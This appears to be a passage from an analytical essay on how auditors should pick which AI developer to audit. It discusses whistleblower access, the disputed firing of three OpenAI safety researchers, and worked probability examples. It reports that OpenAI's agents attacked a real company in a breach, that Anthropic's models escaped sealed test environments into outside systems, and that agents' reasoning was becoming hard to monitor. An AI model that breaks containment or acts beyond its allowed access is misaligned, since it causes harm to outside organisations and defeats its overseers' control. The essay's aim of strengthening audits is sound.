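A private auditor can't expect to hear from insiders through official channels. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymized, aggregated summaries of employees' reports each year, but auditors won't be able to use them to choose which developer to audit. An auditor that already has an agreement with a developer can instead have it state in writing that any employee may contact the auditor privately about safety, and which subjects remain off limits.

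### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and two linked their dismissal to contacts with outside evaluators. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ, presents both sides.

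Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason in her case was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove.

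OpenAI disputes that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and still intended to bring them into the company. METR declined to comment.

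Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have a personal interest in their version. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person also raises legitimate concerns. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous OpenAI's internal models are.

They matter more because they may limit what an auditor can learn there. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good cause, its staff may not know what they can safely tell an outsider. In the earlier example of 15 random interviews, if half of the 5 per cent of staff who know about a missing model keep quiet, the chance of hearing about it falls from 54 to 32 per cent.

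An auditor could treat the dispute as a complaint and conduct a narrow review. The auditor could read OpenAI's record of its internal investigation and the messages at issue in confidence, then check whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches by staff who had no contact with outside evaluators. The review would take days and would show how much weight to give future interviews at OpenAI.

### How far an incident should move a developer up the list

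An incident like the Hugging Face breach is harder to dismiss than a test result because the agents attacked a real company, so the behavior is already known to occur outside a test. But the developer that reports an incident isn't necessarily the one most in need of an audit.

Suppose that two developers, G and H, each have a 30 per cent chance of a serious weakness in how they contain their agents, and that such a weakness causes an incident within a year 60 per cent of the time. G has good monitoring and would find and report 70 per cent of incidents, while H would find and report only 10 per cent. After a year, G has reported an incident and H has not. The lack of a report lowers H's chance of a weakness only to 29 per cent. G's incident shows that it had a weakness, which it has since tried to repair. If the repair has an 80 per cent chance of having worked, there is a 20 per cent chance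 that G still has the weakness, so auditors should start with H. If the repair has only a 50 per cent chance of having worked, G is more likely than H to have a weakness, and auditors should start with G.

The order of audits depends on whether OpenAI's repairs after the breach worked, so a selector should first send someone to check them. OpenAI reported many measures, including locking away the main model, restricting internet access and delaying its largest training runs. Verifying these would probably take much less time than a full audit, and the result would show whether to stay at OpenAI or move on to another developer.

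One developer's incident is also evidence about other developers that work in similar ways. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has disclosed that its models, too, left supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, and METR is investigating. After such cases at two leading developers, a selector should raise the estimate for every company that runs powerful agents in similar tests. In the example, this would raise H's estimate above 0.29.

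Auditing only the companies that report incidents would also encourage them to report less. The evidence for Hawley's charge that OpenAI recklessly continued its tests comes from OpenAI's own account, as The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out. Hawley had good reason to ask about this, but other developers will have noticed that OpenAI published the account and was then investigated. Wijk and colleagues were aware of this problem and admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

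Asking every developer the same questions reduces the penalty for being open. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti* reports that three House Democrats asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to provide, by October 2, complete inventories of their models' attempts to access outside systems. A selector could send a similar request twice a year that also covers internal systems. It should also ask how each company searched and how many of its agents' records it examined, because a developer that never looked can truthfully report that it found nothing.
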